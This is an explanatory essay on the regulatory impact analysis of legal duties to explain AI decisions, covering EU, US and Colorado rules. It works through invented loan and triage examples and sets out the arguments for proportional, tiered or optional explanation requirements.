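# Regulatory impact analysis of mandatory explanations for AI systems: costs, safety benefits and who pays

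## What explanation duties require and how regulatory impact analysis works

An explanation duty is a legal requirement to explain how an artificial intelligence (AI) system works, or how it contributed to a particular decision. The explanation may go to a regulator, to a business that uses the system, or to the person whose application or claim the system helped to decide. The European Union, the United States and the state of Colorado all have such duties, most of which concern credit, work, housing, insurance and public services. Governments use regulatory impact analysis to compare a proposed rule's costs and benefits with those of the alternatives, including doing nothing. People disagree about whether this analysis should decide when the law requires an explanation, and those who think it should disagree about what it would show.

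Explanation duties are meant to address a problem described on the European Commission's *AI Act* overview page. Often nobody can find out why an AI system produced a given output, which makes it hard to tell whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged, for example when applying for a job or a public benefit. Lawmakers distinguish between the provider, who develops or sells a system, the deployer, who uses it, and the person affected by the decisions it helps make.

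### One refused loan

In a made-up example, a woman asks a bank for a €10,000 loan and is refused. The bank scores applicants with the kind of points table lenders have used for decades. Everyone starts with 500 points. The bank adds 10 for each year in the current job, up to ten years. It subtracts 2 for each percentage point of income that goes on existing debts, and 30 for each payment missed in the past two years. Anyone who reaches 440 gets the loan. She has been in her job for two years, pays 40% of her income towards existing debts and missed one payment in the past two years, so she scores 500 + 20 − 80 − 30 = 410.

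The bank could explain the model in general by giving her the table. She could then work out her own score or anyone else's, but she would have to do the arithmetic and know what the bank believes about her.

Or the bank could explain why it refused her in particular. Any reason for a low score depends on a comparison with somebody. Suppose the average applicant has six years in the job, pays 25% of income on debts and has half a missed payment. Compared with that average, she loses 40 points on job tenure, 30 on debt and 15 on the missed payment, so the bank would name her short time in the job first. Now suppose the bank compares her with people who only just passed, who average three years, 30% and one missed payment. She loses 10 points on tenure, 20 on debt and nothing on the missed payment, so the bank would name debt first, even though its model and her application are unchanged. Neither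 answer is false, and the official commentary on Regulation B, the American rule on credit refusals, allows a lender to use either method.

She probably wants an explanation of what she could change. She is 30 points short, and could make them up by cutting her debt payments from 40% of her income to 25%, staying in her job for three more years, or waiting for the missed payment to drop out of the two-year window. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation because it describes a similar case in which the answer would have been yes. It doesn't have to reveal the rest of the table. A list of reasons is not a substitute, because she can't work out from "debt" alone how much less debt would be enough.

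All of these are easy to provide here because the points table is an interpretable model, meaning one simple enough for a person to follow directly how inputs lead to outputs. Many AI systems are not. Pavlidis (2024), in *Unlocking the Black Box*, notes that people can often see what goes into a model and what comes out, yet struggle to determine how it gets from one to the other. The model may have many layers and strongly non-linear behaviour, and the patterns it has learned may not match any feature a human would recognise. Pavlidis also distinguishes transparency, which reveals a system's inner workings, from explainability, which must also make the decision understandable. For example, a bank could publish every parameter of a neural network and the applicant might still not understand the decision.

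For such models, developers turn to post hoc explanations, accounts of a decision that a separate method produces afterwards. A common method varies the applicant's details slightly, records how the score changes, and reports the details that changed it most. The account may not match what the model did. For example, a complex model might take off 60 points only when an applicant has both less than three years in the job and debts above 30% of income. A method that changes one detail at a time will find that a longer tenure would restore 60 points, and that lower debt would too. It will report two penalties of 60 points, although the model applied only one. An applicant who trusts the report may try to fix both problems when fixing either would have been enough.

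### Who owes what to whom

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its main requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III. The Commission's examples include CV-sorting software and credit scoring that can prevent someone from getting a loan. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a medical device, that the EU safety laws in Annex I already cover.

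Article 13 of the Act requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, according to the current consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page. The provider must also supply instructions for use. These must include the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances in which it could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, the measures for human oversight, and the computing resources and maintenance it needs. They must also describe the system's capacity to give information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". The article names no explanation technique and does not expressly require an interpretable model. If the bank in the example bought its scoring system, it would receive something like a manual under Article 13, but the woman it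 refused would receive nothing.

Her claim would come under Article 86, which binds the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 86* page lists three conditions. The deployer must have based a decision about her on the output of a high-risk system from Annex III (the critical-infrastructure category is exempt). The decision must have legal effects or affect her to a similar degree. It must also, in her own view, harm her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

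How much that requires in practice is debatable. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, interprets the phrase broadly. It argues that the explanation should tell a consumer enough to spot breaches of the Act, such as missing human oversight or biased data, and to complain about them. It also recommends that deployers explain without waiting for a request. The wording alone would support a much less detailed answer, perhaps a paragraph stating that a score played a part and that debt weighed against her. The cost of complying could differ several-fold between these readings, so any estimate of it depends heavily on the reading used.

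The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) introduced similar duties earlier. Article 22 gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them significantly. Where the exception rests on a contract or the person's consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the decision's significance and likely consequences. The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that determines why and how to process the data, which here is normally the bank. Pavlidis (2024) cited a European Parliament study that listed the lack of concrete explanation obligations among the GDPR's shortcomings. The EU's Court of Justice has since ruled that the GDPR gives people a genuine right to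 an explanation of specific automated decisions.

Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right to an explanation, so it covers cases that the GDPR does not. If a loan officer looks at an applicant's score, reads the file and then refuses the loan, the decision may no longer be based solely on automation. In that case, the GDPR's provisions on automated decisions do not apply, and the applicant has to rely on Article 86.

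In the United States, the main explanation duty in consumer lending dates from 1976, when Congress added it to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Regulation B implements it. A creditor who refuses an application must give the applicant a statement of the specific, principal reasons, or tell her that she can ask for one. Saying only that she failed to reach a qualifying score or meet the lender's internal standards is not enough. But the creditor need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. Under the official commentary, a notice may list "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. Neither Regulation B nor Article 86 expressly requires the lender to tell her what she could change.

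Colorado repealed its 2024 AI Act, which supporters could call the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States, before it took effect. The replacement, SB26-189, covers "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences decisions about consumers. According to the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, these include decisions about lending, education, employment, housing, insurance, health care and essential government services. The official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, states that a deployer has 30 days after an adverse outcome to send the consumer a plain-language description of the technology's role. Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* adds that the deployer must offer a simple way to request more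 information about the technology and the data it used. The consumer can also have wrong data corrected and obtain meaningful human review.

Regulators can demand explanations too. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act this summer, lets the Commission's AI Office order the operators it supervises to give access to their systems and explain them. Broadly, the office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines.

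### What applies now

The same regulation postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III of the AI Act, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the requirements for those systems (including Article 13) and the obligations of providers and deployers. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. The earlier dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 respectively, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Legislators explained in the recitals that they postponed the dates because technical standards and national authorities were late and keeping the earlier dates risked a large rise in implementation costs.

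For products, the requirements may change as well as the date they apply. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, and it can then limit the matching AI Act requirements, including Article 13. The Act's requirements no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission is to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

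Article 86 is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections, and the amending regulation does not change it. It therefore applied from the general date of application, 2 August 2026. The law firm Steptoe likewise notes that obligations the amendments do not specifically address keep their dates, and a consumer manual from the Austrian Social Ministry (2025) had already given August 2026 as the date for the right to explanation.

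On paper, the woman has had her right to an explanation since the summer, but it is unclear whether she can use it. Article 86 covers high-risk systems, and the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until December 2027. Even then, under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market or in use before that date only if the systems' design changes significantly from then on. Read literally, this excuses nearly every deployer of a system in use today. A bank that installed its scoring model in 2025 and never redesigns it might never have to give her an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. This reading is an inference from the wording, and a court might well decide that legislators meant people to have the right, since they left its start date unchanged.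 If so, for the next year deployers would have to explain systems whose providers do not yet have to give them the Article 13 information.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), Colorado's governor signed the new law on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. The attorney general has until then to adopt rules clarifying what the notices must contain, so deployers may have very little time between seeing the final rules and having to comply.

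| Duty | Who owes it | To whom | What they owe | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | Output the deployer can interpret; instructions for use | Applies from 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | Affected person | Role of the AI system; main elements of the decision | Date unchanged at 2 August 2026; practical reach doubtful before December 2027 |
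| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Controller | Person whose data it processes | Meaningful information about the logic; human intervention and a chance to contest | Applies since May 2018 |
| Regulation B | Creditor | Refused applicant | Specific principal reasons | In force |
| Colorado SB26-189 | Deployer | Consumer with an adverse outcome | Plain-language description within 30 days; more on request; correction and human review | Due to apply from 1 January 2027 |

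Some of these duties require documenting a system, and others require explaining a decision. Article 13 is a documentation duty. The provider does most of the work once per system, and the reader is a professional. Article 86, Regulation B and the Colorado notice require a deployer to explain a decision, so the work recurs with every refusal or every request, and the reader is whoever applied. The GDPR's "logic involved" requirement now works more like a duty to explain a decision, although it sounds like a documentation duty.

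Documentation costs the same however many decisions a system makes, while the cost of explaining individual decisions grows with their number. A lender that spends €200,000 on documentation spends €2 per decision if it makes 100,000 decisions and €100 per decision if it makes 2,000. The benefits also differ. Documentation can help an engineer find a fault that affects everyone, but it will not reveal that the lender has the wrong salary on file for one applicant.

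In 2026 the EU and Colorado both eased system-level duties first. The EU postponed Article 13 but did not change the date of Article 86. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that Colorado dropped the impact assessments its 2024 law would have required of businesses but kept a notice to the individual.

### How an impact analysis proceeds

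Companies would have written those assessments about their own systems, whereas a government writes a regulatory impact analysis about its own proposed rule. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies, publishes guidance called *Regulatory Impact Assessment*, which lists eight basic steps: consult the people affected, define the problem, state the objective, describe the proposal, identify alternatives, analyse costs and benefits, choose a preferred solution, and plan how to monitor the result. Analysts can repeat steps as they learn more.

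Imagine a country with no explanation duty, whose finance ministry proposes that lenders explain every refusal. (The figures are again invented.)

The ministry has to start with a problem that leaves somebody worse off, and the opacity of AI is not enough by itself. For example, lenders in this country might refuse 100,000 loan applications a year, 4,000 of them because of a wrong fact in the file or a fault in the model. The OECD prefers the problem to be stated in numbers, though it accepts that qualitative terms may also matter.

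The next step is to estimate the baseline, which is what would happen without the rule. Perhaps 1,000 of the 4,000 mistakes would be corrected anyway, because people complain and some banks give reasons voluntarily, so the rule could correct at most 3,000. Costs are also measured against the baseline. If a bank already sends reasons to every applicant it refuses, those letters are not a cost of the new law. Baselines can be harder to estimate than this example suggests. An analyst of Article 86 would have to decide how much of what it requires is already required by the GDPR, and what deployers would be doing in 2028 without it.

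The alternatives should include some that involve no regulation. Here the ministry might consider explanations only on request or only for large loans, an annual audit of each model, published error rates, or a voluntary code. A proposal compared only with doing nothing can look good even if it is worse than an alternative the analysis left out.

The most visible cost is compliance, which is what businesses spend on staff time, software, legal advice and record-keeping to obey the rule. Governments often estimate the paperwork part with the Standard Cost Model, which multiplies the time per task by an hourly wage and by how often the task arises. Enforcement also costs money. The rule can also have costs that no one is billed for. If banks replace an accurate model with a simpler, less accurate one because it is easier to explain, the extra defaults and mistaken loan refusals are costs of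 the rule.

Benefits usually depend on a series of events, and fewer people remain at each step. Of the 3,000 applicants with an uncorrected mistake, suppose half read the explanation, a third of those notice the mistake, and the bank reverses its refusal in half of the cases they raise. The result is 3,000 × ½ × ⅓ × ½ = 250 corrected refusals, about one in twelve. If each additional sound loan is worth €2,000 to the borrower and the bank combined, the benefit is €500,000 a year. Banks may also take more care over decisions they will have to explain, and people may value being given a reason even when the refusal stands. The analysis should include these benefits too, although they have no market price.

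Analysts then set out who gains and who pays, and finally compare the alternatives by net benefit, which is total benefits minus total costs, both counted against the baseline. An analyst who wants the most good from a rule picks the alternative with the highest net benefit. The ratio of benefits to costs is a poor guide because a very small rule can have a high ratio and achieve almost nothing.

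Governments do not always go through all this, and the OECD does not ask them to. It advises matching the depth of the analysis to the importance of the rule, and warns against treating every assessment as a full quantitative cost-benefit exercise. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026), reports that the European Commission carried out no separate impact assessment for the 2026 amendments to the AI Act on the ground that its changes were technical, and that some stakeholders disagreed. The Commission's own toolbox calls for an assessment whenever a proposal is likely to have major impacts and the Commission has a choice between policy options. Postponing the high-risk rules by more than a year looks like such a choice. The Commission did estimate that its proposal would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs, but the net benefit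 cannot be calculated without an estimate of what people would lose by waiting longer for the protections.

### Social costs and transfers

Some of the money that changes hands because of a rule is not a cost to society. When a bank employee spends an hour writing explanations, that hour is gone, and nobody else gets it. Economists call this a social cost. When money merely moves from one party to another they call it a transfer, and it cancels out of net benefit because one side's loss is the other's gain. Fines are the standard example. Under the amended AI Act, fines that the AI Office collects go into the EU's general budget, so a company that pays €1 million is poorer by the amount by which the public purse is richer. (The lawyers on both sides are a social cost.)

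Transfers cause two problems in an analysis of explanation duties. The first is double counting. If banks spend €500,000 on explanations and recover it through higher loan fees, the total cost is still €500,000. The fees shift that cost to borrowers and add to it only to the extent that they deter some people from borrowing.

The other problem is that a transfer may be what the affected person cares about. Suppose the bank had approved the woman's loan at 9%, and an explanation let her show that the correct rate was 7%. On €10,000, she saves about €200 in the first year and the bank loses about €200, so the correction adds roughly zero to net benefit. It appears only under distribution, which is one reason analysts report distribution separately.

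### How much explanation to require

A ministry rarely faces a plain choice between explanation and none. It can ask for a little or a lot, and the useful comparison is between each addition's own cost and its own gain. Carrying on with the invented country:

| Each refused applicant receives | Added cost | Added benefit | Net benefit so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main reasons | €0.2m | €0.5m | €0.3m |
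| …and the figures the bank used | €0.3m | €0.5m | €0.5m |
| …and what she could change | €0.2m | €0.2m | €0.5m |
| …and a call with a loan officer | €1.5m | €0.3m | −€0.7m |

Giving people the figures doubles the number who notice a mistake, so the benefit exceeds the cost. Telling them what to change brings back some applicants who would have given up, and the benefit just equals the cost. The phone call helps another 150 people at €10,000 each. On these numbers, the ministry should stop at the third row or just before it, where the cost of further explanation equals its benefit.

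Let *q* be the amount of explanation, *B*(*q*) the total benefit and *C*(*q*) the total cost. Net benefit, *B*(*q*) − *C*(*q*), peaks where the two curves have the same slope, *B*′(*q*) = *C*′(*q*), provided that benefits rise faster than costs before that point and more slowly after it. A package that stops at the third row costs €0.7 million and yields €1.2 million. The whole package, including the phone call, costs €2.2 million and yields €1.5 million, so a critic who looked only at its totals could wrongly conclude that explanations fail the test. Similarly, the official commentary on Regulation B does not require creditors to list any particular number of reasons, but notes that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

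The proviso about slopes quite plausibly fails for explanations. Suppose the main reasons alone help nobody, because an applicant who reads "debt" cannot check it without seeing the figure the bank used. The first row would then cost €0.2 million and bring no benefit, so an analyst who moved up one step at a time would reject even that first step. Yet reasons and figures together would still cost €0.5 million and bring €1 million in benefits. Where an explanation is worthless until it reaches a certain quality, analysts have to compare whole packages.

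How much explanation the ministry should require also depends on how much a mistake costs the person affected. If each corrected refusal were worth €20,000 instead of €2,000, the call with the loan officer would bring €3 million in benefits at a cost of €1.5 million, and the ministry should require it.

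## The case for requiring explanations in proportion to the stakes

With these invented figures, a single rule about calls with loan officers would be wrong for either €2,000 mistakes or €20,000 ones. Supporters of proportional requirements argue from examples like this that the law should require an explanation where its benefit to society exceeds its cost. Since both depend on the setting, they think the requirement should too.

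*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017), by a Harvard working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, starts with how people already require explanations from each other. A doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients. The profession therefore requires new graduates to explain their decisions to senior doctors, but mostly doesn't require this of experienced doctors, who make fewer errors and whose time is worth more.

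The group concluded that people feel entitled to an explanation when three conditions are met. The decision must affect someone other than the person who made it. Someone must be able to use knowledge of a mistake to put it right or decide better next time. There must also be some reason to suspect a mistake, such as an irrelevant input, a baffling result or a decision-maker with a motive to cheat. A gambler who wins at roulette owes the casino no account of her strategy, because the casino could do nothing with it. All three conditions come in degrees, so a serious injury that is easy to put right warrants an explanation on weaker suspicion than a trivial one does.

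"Accountability of AI Under the Law: The Role of Explanation" contrasts a smart toaster with a loan model. If the law made every AI system explain every decision, the toaster would have to explain how it determined that the bread was ready, and the manufacturer might drop the feature. For the loan model, the paper suggests that society might accept extra expense and slightly lower accuracy to check that the model does not discriminate.

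"Accountability of AI Under the Law: The Role of Explanation" recommends that, for now, AI systems should be able to explain themselves wherever the law would require a human to. A weaker standard would let a lender escape its duties by handing decisions to software, while a stricter one would make developers pay for explanations the law doesn't require. However, a doctor sued two years after a decision can still describe her reasoning, whereas an AI system that stored nothing about the case cannot reconstruct how it reached its decision. Its designers therefore have to decide what to store before anyone knows which decisions people will dispute.

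The human standard is easy to apply to loans, where Regulation B already covers both human and automated refusals. It is less useful where no human ever did the job. The third condition is also hard to meet when a model is opaque, because a refused applicant may see nothing odd about the refusal. Doshi-Velez and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that distrust of the decision-maker's incentives can justify an explanation even when nothing looks wrong. But that entitles every refused applicant to an explanation, so the cost is that of explaining all refusals, not just the suspicious ones.

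### Choosing a level of explanation

Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, set out a procedure for applying the principle. They accept that companies will pay for some explanations without any law, because customers want them or a safety certificate depends on them. But the harm from hidden discrimination or lost privacy falls largely on other people, so without regulation companies will explain too little.

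Their procedure has three steps. An analyst first describes the context using four factors:

- who will receive the explanation, how expert they are and how much time they have
- what harm the system could do, and how an explanation might help
- which laws and fundamental rights apply
- whether the system needs explanations to work at all, for instance to win users' trust

The analyst then looks at which technical tools are available. Finally, the analyst chooses explanations of both the whole system ("global") and single decisions ("local"), aiming for the highest net benefit.

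They list seven kinds of cost. Developers have to design the explanation function, and no one technique suits every product or country. Developers may also give up accuracy by choosing a model that is easier to explain, for example in money-laundering detection. Storing a log of every decision is expensive. One proposed recorder for self-driving cars, modelled on those in aircraft, could hold only the last three hours of driving. Disclosure can expose trade secrets, and may hurt small competitors more than large ones.

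Fifth, requiring explanations can conflict with other policies, such as security and privacy. Explaining a fraud filter's decisions shows fraudsters how to avoid it. When a European airport gate deletes its face scans to protect privacy, officials cannot later tell a traveller why it turned her away. Sixth, anyone who gives a reason comes under pressure to apply it again, even when the next case is different. Compliance work can also delay new products.

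Many of these effects have no price. Beaudouin and colleagues would still list them and score each one low, medium or high, then do the same for the benefits. The result is a sliding scale. They write that, as a general rule, explanations bring greater benefits when the potential harm is greater, and those benefits justify greater costs.

CERRE's *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a think-tank report co-written by Winston Maxwell, one of the 2020 authors, defines the purpose of each explanation more precisely. It combines four audiences (developers, human operators, people affected, and regulators or judges) with five purposes, such as contesting a decision or checking a single result. For a social network's terrorist-content detector, only eight of the twenty combinations call for an explanation. For example, the operator who reviews an alert needs to know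 what triggered it, and the person whose post was taken down needs enough information to challenge the removal. CERRE recommends that companies test each of these explanations on the kind of person meant to use it.

### A film and an emergency department

An AI system might suggest films on a streaming service, or score patients arriving at an emergency department so that a nurse can decide who sees a doctor first.

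The film viewer has no expertise and no particular reason to read an explanation. The worst likely harm from a poor recommendation is watching a film they don't enjoy. The EU's Digital Services Act makes online platforms describe the main parameters of their recommender systems, but a service that streams only its own catalogue probably falls outside it. If a line such as "because you watched" persuades people to press play, the service will provide it without being required to. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, cites interviews and diary studies in which users of media recommenders rarely wanted explanations, and the effort of reading one could outweigh its benefit.

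The triage nurse is an expert with perhaps a minute to spare. Patients, their families and accident investigators may want explanations later and have more time to read them. A patient can die if the AI system's triage score is too low, and the AI Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. The provider will therefore have to provide documentation, and the hospital will have to give affected patients an explanation. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) describes these duties as separate layers. The hospital also has its own reason to want explanations, since nurses may ignore a score they don't trust.

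Plausible cost scores might look like this, though nobody has measured them:

| Cost | Film suggestions | Emergency triage |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Low: one line under the title | High: different explanations for nurse, patient and investigator |
| Lost accuracy | Low: slightly worse suggestions | High: sick patients wait longer |
| Logs | High: perhaps 400 million suggestions a day | Low: perhaps 200 patients a day |
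| Trade secrets | Medium: services compete on their rankings | Medium: so do suppliers of triage tools |
| Security and privacy | Medium: viewing habits can be revealing | Medium: patients could learn which symptoms to exaggerate |
| Lost flexibility | Low: nobody expects consistency | Medium: priorities may have to change in an epidemic |
| Slower innovation | Medium: frequent updates would each need checking | Medium: updates need retesting, much of which safety rules require anyway |

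Explaining a film suggestion has little benefit, so the law should require no explanation, or at most a general description of how the ranking works. It should not require a log of every suggestion. Explaining a triage score could have large benefits. The nurse might see the two or three findings that affected the score most, with a warning if a reading is missing. The hospital would keep full technical logs for investigators and give patients a plain account on request.

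Triage scores higher than film suggestions on three rows, the same on three, and lower on logs. Low-stakes systems often make far more decisions than high-stakes ones, so requiring the same logging from every system could be most expensive for those where it has the least benefit.

The seven categories also leave out the time spent reading explanations. Beaudouin and colleagues treat it as part of the context, and CERRE mentions it briefly as a cost. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), a study of finance professionals, treats the delay in producing explanations as a consideration separate from accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance and cost. If a nurse takes 20 seconds to read each triage explanation, reading them for 200 patients a day takes more than an hour.

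### High stakes and useless explanations

The sliding scale makes sense only if explanations are more valuable when more is at stake, which is true only if they lead someone to act better. Suppose the tool scores 1,000 patients a year too low, and nurses catch 400 of these mistakes unaided. If explanations raise that to 450, the benefit is 50 times the harm of a missed case. If they change nothing, there is no benefit, however serious the illnesses. But explanations might also reassure the nurses, so that they catch only 380. The hospital would then have paid for explanations that led to 20 more missed cases, and the more serious the illnesses, the greater the harm.

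Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, measure an explanation's value by how much it improves decisions. *R*₀ is the best average result an ideal decision-maker could achieve knowing how often each outcome occurs but nothing about the case at hand. If the same person knew every detail of the case, the best average result would rise to *R*ₓ. The difference, *R*ₓ − *R*₀, is the most that better use of those details could add for someone who would otherwise decide on the frequencies alone. In practice, an explanation adds *B*₁ − *B*₀, the average result real people achieve with it minus the result they achieve without it. If every outcome matters ten times as much, both differences grow tenfold, including any loss from an explanation that makes decisions worse.

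They also prove that an ideal decision-maker gains nothing from an explanation, because it is derived entirely from the case details and the model's prediction, which the decision-maker already has. So an explanation can help a nurse with the full chart only if she has overlooked or misread some of the information she was given. The proof does not cover a borrower who was refused a loan and has never seen her file. She may learn things from an explanation that she had no other way of learning, such as that her file lists the wrong salary. This seems a good reason to judge explanations for affected people separately from explanations for professionals, even when the stakes are the same.

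Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments and found that explanations raised people's accuracy at spotting fake hotel reviews by 8 to 10 percentage points, but made almost no difference when people judged whether a product review was positive. Much of the gain in the hotel task may have had little to do with the model's reasons, because highlighting words at random raised accuracy by 7 points.

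Defenders of proportionality anticipated this objection. Doshi-Velez and colleagues require that someone be able to act on an explanation, and Beaudouin and colleagues consider both how an explanation might help and what harm the system could do. The objection does apply to the general rule that explanations bring more benefit when a system can do more harm, which is the easiest part to write into law. CERRE is more careful. It warns that explanations can make people complacent, as a study of automated investment advice found, and says an explanation is valuable to the extent that it achieves its purpose.

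It proposes testing explanations on users and says that four or five people are sometimes enough. A test that small might show whether nurses understand a display, but it is unlikely to show whether they catch more mistakes. If five nurses each work through 20 ordinary cases and the tool is wrong about 1.4% of the time, they will see about one or two errors between them. To measure whether they catch more mistakes, the testers would have to plant errors and recruit many more nurses.

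Asking people which explanations they like is not enough either. Participants in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) rated complete explanations highest overall, though their ratings of each type varied with the situation. These ratings support the claim that context matters, but they are weak evidence of what people would do with the explanations.

### What the scores can hide

Scoring has a different weakness, which is that labels such as low, medium and high don't establish which option has the lower total cost. Suppose one way of explaining the triage tool has a single high cost and another has three medium ones. If low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, the first totals 3 and the second 6. If they count as 1, 10 and 100, the first totals 100 and the second 30. Beaudouin and colleagues give no formula for combining the labels. An official who wants the rule can also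 score lost accuracy as medium, and an opponent can score it as high, without either having to defend a number.

The categories also overlap. Design work that delays a product could be counted under both design and slower innovation. Part of the loss from a revealed trade secret is a transfer to competitors. Lost flexibility may even be a benefit. If explaining one refusal makes a lender apply the same rule to the next applicant, the result is roughly what discrimination law is meant to achieve.

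Supporters of scoring reply that counting only effects with a price is often worse. Such an analysis would include the programmers' hours but omit a patient's interest in knowing why she waited, in effect scoring it zero. A table of rough scores at least shows where people disagree. In a close case, an analyst could replace the rough score with a break-even figure, the smallest benefit that would cover the costs.

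Beaudouin and colleagues would also have an independent regulator check the operator's risk assessment. For a risky system, the operator would list everything that could go wrong, with its severity and probability, and show how explanations and other measures reduce the risk. The regulator would challenge the assessment and improve it where necessary. The agreed measures would bind the operator, and the regulator could audit and fine it. They borrow this process from the safety rules for offshore oil rigs and compare it to risk management in European insurance. The regulator's review should catch a plainly self-serving score, but it would still struggle to correct an honest guess because there is so little evidence. Doshi-Velez and colleagues admitted in 2017 that there was little data on what explanations cost. Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, surveyed 58 papers on the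 field's open problems and listed only one as raising the economics of explanations.

Scoring is good enough for toasters and films, where any plausible numbers give the same answer. It helps least in close cases, when a ministry most needs an analysis.

### Tiers and waivers

A government with hundreds of AI systems cannot run a separate study of each, so recent proposals sort systems into tiers. *SCITUS* (2026), a framework for adapting an American AI risk standard to Canadian rules, uses four impact levels. Systems at the lowest level need only basic explanations, those at the middle two need detailed ones, and those at the highest need explanations in real time. Systems at the top two levels would produce explanations automatically rather than on request. Tiers are cheap to administer and easy for companies to predict. But because the tier depends on impact, the rules could require real-time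 explanations that nobody has time to use.

Tiered requirements also conflict most with accuracy in the top tier, where the explanation rules are strictest and a wrong answer does the most damage. In *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) suggest that financial regulators match explanation requirements to the risk of each use and make developers justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one. But they would also let regulators waive part of the requirement when a complex model is "unambiguously and significantly better" and falls only a little short on explainability.

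The waiver would come with conditions. A bank might have to regularly test whether the model's results are stable, monitor its outputs, strengthen human oversight and install an automatic cut-off for extreme situations. Where errors could seriously harm customers or the bank, it would have to be ready to stop using the model quickly.

This revises the sliding scale, because a high-stakes system could need less explanation if it makes sufficiently fewer mistakes. It also requires better evidence than a rating of low, medium or high. The bank would have to compare the complex model with simpler ones under varied conditions and show how much better it performs. The bank would then rely mainly on testing, monitoring and the ability to switch the model off.

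## The case for optional explanations, audits or outcome tests instead of a mandate

Some economists and doctors would go further than such waivers and drop the duty to explain, at least in some settings. They would instead make explanations optional for firms, audit the systems, or judge the systems by their results. An impact analysis has to compare a mandate with each of these alternatives.

### Optional explanation

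If customers value explanations, firms have a reason to offer them without a law. Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, examined this argument with a model of two competing firms. These could be insurers that use AI to set premiums. A customer's benefit from buying is

*V* + *θq* − *p* − *t*(1 − *ξ*)*d*

Here *V* is the basic value of the product, *q* its quality, *θ* how much she cares about quality, and *p* the price. The last term is her annoyance at a poor explanation. The level of explanation, *ξ*, runs from 0 (none) to 1 (full), *d* measures how badly the firm's style of explanation suits her case, and *t* is how much that bothers her. Quality costs a firm *βq*², while explanations are free.

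A regulator sets the explanation level *ξ* to maximise total welfare, which is the firms' profits plus the customers' benefits. A mandate requires both firms to explain at that level, while the optional regime also lets each firm give no explanation. The firms then choose their quality and finally their prices.

The outcome depends on *β* multiplied by *t*. When this is small, customers choose mainly on quality. One firm sells a good product, the other sells a basic one at half the price, and neither firm's profit depends on *ξ*. Both are willing to explain without a mandate, so a mandate adds nothing. This willingness is fragile, because with even a small cost of explaining, both firms would earn more if neither gave explanations.

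When *βt* is larger, explanations affect which firm people choose. For example, if one insurer lists the factors that raised the premium and the other says what would lower it, each can charge more to the customers who prefer its kind of explanation. If explanation is optional, neither firm explains when the regulator sets a low explanation level. When the level is high, only the better-quality firm explains, and it raises its quality and price while its rival cuts both. A mandate makes both firms explain, and Mohammadi and colleagues find that total welfare is generally higher than under the optional regime, or at least no lower.

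The harm in their title comes from requiring full explanation. As explanations become fuller, the difference in style matters less and customers compare prices instead. When the two firms explain in different styles, the equations imply that each charges *t*(1 − *ξ*) and makes a profit of *t*(1 − *ξ*)/2 − 1/(144*β*) per person in the market. With *t* = €100 and *β* = 0.01, the results are:

| Level of explanation | Price | Each firm's profit per person in the market |
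|---|---|---|
| 90% | €10 | €4.31 |
| 95% | €5 | €1.81 |
| 100% | €0 | −€0.69 |

At 100% neither firm can recover what it spends on quality, so both leave and customers lose the product. Until then, customers gain from every price cut. The regulator can avoid the collapse by stopping somewhat short of full explanation, and the necessary gap shrinks as *βt* grows. If both firms explain in the same style, the price war starts much earlier. With the same numbers, the regulator could require only about 44% before the model stops having a stable outcome. (That is a warning sign, but it doesn't show that real firms would leave.)

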